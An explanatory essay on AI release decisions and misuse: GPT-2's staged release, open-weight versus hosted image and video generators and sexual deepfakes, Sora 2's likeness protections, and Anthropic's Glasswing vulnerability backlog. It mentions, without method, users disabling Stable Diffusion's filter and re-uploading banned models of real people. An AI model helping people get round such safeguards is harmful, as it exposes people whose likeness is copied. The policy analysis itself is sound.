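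Shevlane and Dafoe think many kinds of AI misuse exploit weaknesses that are hard to fix, more like a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software. A cloned voice can fool an employee because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit they can't quickly change. Similarly, a woman can't change her face once software can copy it. Detectors are of limited help because a program that caught cloned voices would have to listen to private calls. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases".

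Human habits can change somewhat. A company can require staff to call back before sending money, though each company has to adopt the rule separately. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress, which could make a release worthwhile even if it made people somewhat less safe.

They reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a profession that can agree on a rule, but less helpful to a company whose rivals will publish regardless of what it does.

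### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced this choice in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2. It worried that people would use the model to fabricate news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, so it first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

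*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during the nine months OpenAI gave outside researchers early access and watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. The people it found discussing misuse showed little technical understanding and no sign of building anything.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the second-smallest version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

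By then two master's students at Brown University had published a copy of GPT-2, partly to show how easy it was. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the delay didn't help much because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but thought the delay might set a useful precedent. OpenAI concluded that staged release was worth repeating.

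OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" when it released the full GPT-2 model, though it admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The delay in releasing the model probably contributed little to this. Even after a copy was public, GPT-2 was not much use to spammers because it needed a good deal of human supervision to produce convincing messages. OpenAI correctly predicted the kinds of misuse, but they became common only with much better models.

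### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, close accounts, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no such control over their copies.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI hosted DALL-E 2 and filtered both its training data and users' requests. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a filter, but users could turn the filter off and the company could not enforce the licence. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making them. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*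 (2023), Stability AI had at first offered only hosted access, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in video. They counted how often each of ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in searches of three sexual and three general forums on Reddit. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual forums and 40% on the general ones. They also searched Civitai, a site where people share models and what they make with them. Wan had produced 94% of the sexual videos on the site and 91% of the others, so its share there mostly reflects its general popularity. The searches could not distinguish fakes of real people from sexual material that wronged nobody.

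The best evidence that filtering training data reduces abuse comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. The table shows how many adapted versions users had shared on Civitai.

| Generation | Sexual images in the training data | Sexual adaptations | Sexual adaptations per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Mostly left in | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently left in | 19,015 | 69 |

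The number of sexual adaptations fell by a factor of about 200 from the first generation to the second. But the figures imply that other adaptations also fell, by a factor of about 80, so most of the drop came from people avoiding version 2.x altogether. The fall from 49 to 20 per 100 is a better measure of the filter's own effect, though it may also have other causes, since the model changed in other ways and users complained that it was bad at celebrities and artists' styles.

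The filter may have driven some users away, and Stability AI seems to have dropped it for its next generation of models after a backlash. A company that filters its data therefore risks losing users to one that doesn't, which is a reason to require filtering from every developer. The requirement would have to specify how well the filter must work, because Alibaba said it had filtered Wan's data too.

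Kamachee and colleagues also defend safeguards that determined users can get around. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort may put them off. The evidence is indirect. In one study of online piracy, removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although people could still find pirated copies. Nudification sites weaken the comparison, because one skilled person can download a model and build a site that thousands of unskilled people use. Extra effort will deter those people only if the sites are also hard to find or pay for.

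Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months. This showed that an organised group can quickly restore models that one site removes, although the ban did make them harder to find for a while.

Hosting a model offers little protection if the company allows the abuse, as X did with Grok. However, X could restrict Grok for everyone within about two weeks, and nobody can restrict downloaded copies of Wan that way.

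### Sora 2

OpenAI had more control over Sora 2, the hosted video model it launched with a social app on 30 September 2025. Performers had to opt in before users could imitate their face or voice. The actor Bryan Cranston nevertheless found that people were generating videos of him, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI then agreed to work with the actors' union and talent agencies on stronger protections.

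The opt-in rule did not cover the dead, so users made videos of historical figures doing things they never would have done, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*. In October, OpenAI stopped users from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his family complained, and said the estates of other public figures could request the same treatment (CP24, 2025). Relatives therefore had to find the videos before they could object. A famous actor or the King family can expect a quick answer from OpenAI, but a private person may have to wait much longer.

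OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, and its notice *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said other companies' software would lose access on 24 September. OpenAI told CBS News (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*) that it was concentrating its efforts as demand for computing power grew, and did not give misuse as the reason. The app was also losing popularity.

Closing Sora probably did little to reduce the supply of deepfakes. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the best version of Sora 2 then ranked only 19th among text-to-video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. By October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to bring it back.

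### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software should be the best case for defenders, since its makers can patch it. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

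Anthropic also looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table compares Anthropic's totals for May, which Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known patches | Still open, as far as Anthropic knows |
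|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. The share of flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still open tripled.

Critics cite a lower count of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of individual flaws and found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The 217 is almost certainly too low, since Anthropic updates the list only occasionally and its own dashboard shows 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The backlog is therefore good evidence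 about open-source projects but weak evidence about large companies.

A company can find software flaws faster than people can fix them because it can search more code by running more copies of a model. For each reported flaw, a person has to check that it is real, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and release it. Users then have to install the patch. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

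False alarms use up the same people's time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They may do better on simpler flaws, and newer models have since come out.

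A slow repair gives attackers more time to find the same flaw. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, the risk is 5% when the maintainer fixes it after one month and 46% when the fix takes a year. VulnCheck noticed that maintainers had patched some flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that independent discovery does happen.

So far there is little sign that attackers are using these flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 9 November. It credits Anthropic with 442 of them, two of which attackers had exploited. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attacks should also be rare if defenders find and fix the flaws first.

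### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of open weights argue that outside researchers need them to study a model's failures, and that a few companies should not control such a powerful technology. Open weights also help defenders who have no special access, as Hugging Face found when commercial filters blocked its investigation. Anthropic has partly addressed this concern, though it still chooses who qualifies for its help. It offers open-source projects free scans and, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, has opened its models to more defenders through three levels of access.

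Supporters of restriction reply that a developer can release a withheld model later but can never take back a released one. Waiting therefore has some value when the dangers are uncertain, though it also delays the benefits.

The two sides disagree partly about how soon attackers would get a similar model anyway. If they would have one within weeks, restriction mainly holds back defenders. If it would take them a year, restriction gives defenders time to prepare, which helps only if they can use that time. At three patches a day, open-source maintainers with a six-month head start could fix about 550 flaws, roughly an eighth of those still open in November. Doubling the number of people who write patches would help about as much as another six months of restriction, without keeping the model from anyone.

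Delaying release helps less with media generators, because a person's face can't be patched like software. A delay can still give legislators and platforms time to prepare, but safeguards built into the model matter more. Kamachee and colleagues accept that open-weight models have important benefits and do not want to prohibit them. A developer can remove sexual images from a video model's training data and still publish a model that is useful for most other purposes. The same approach would work badly for a model that finds security flaws, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.
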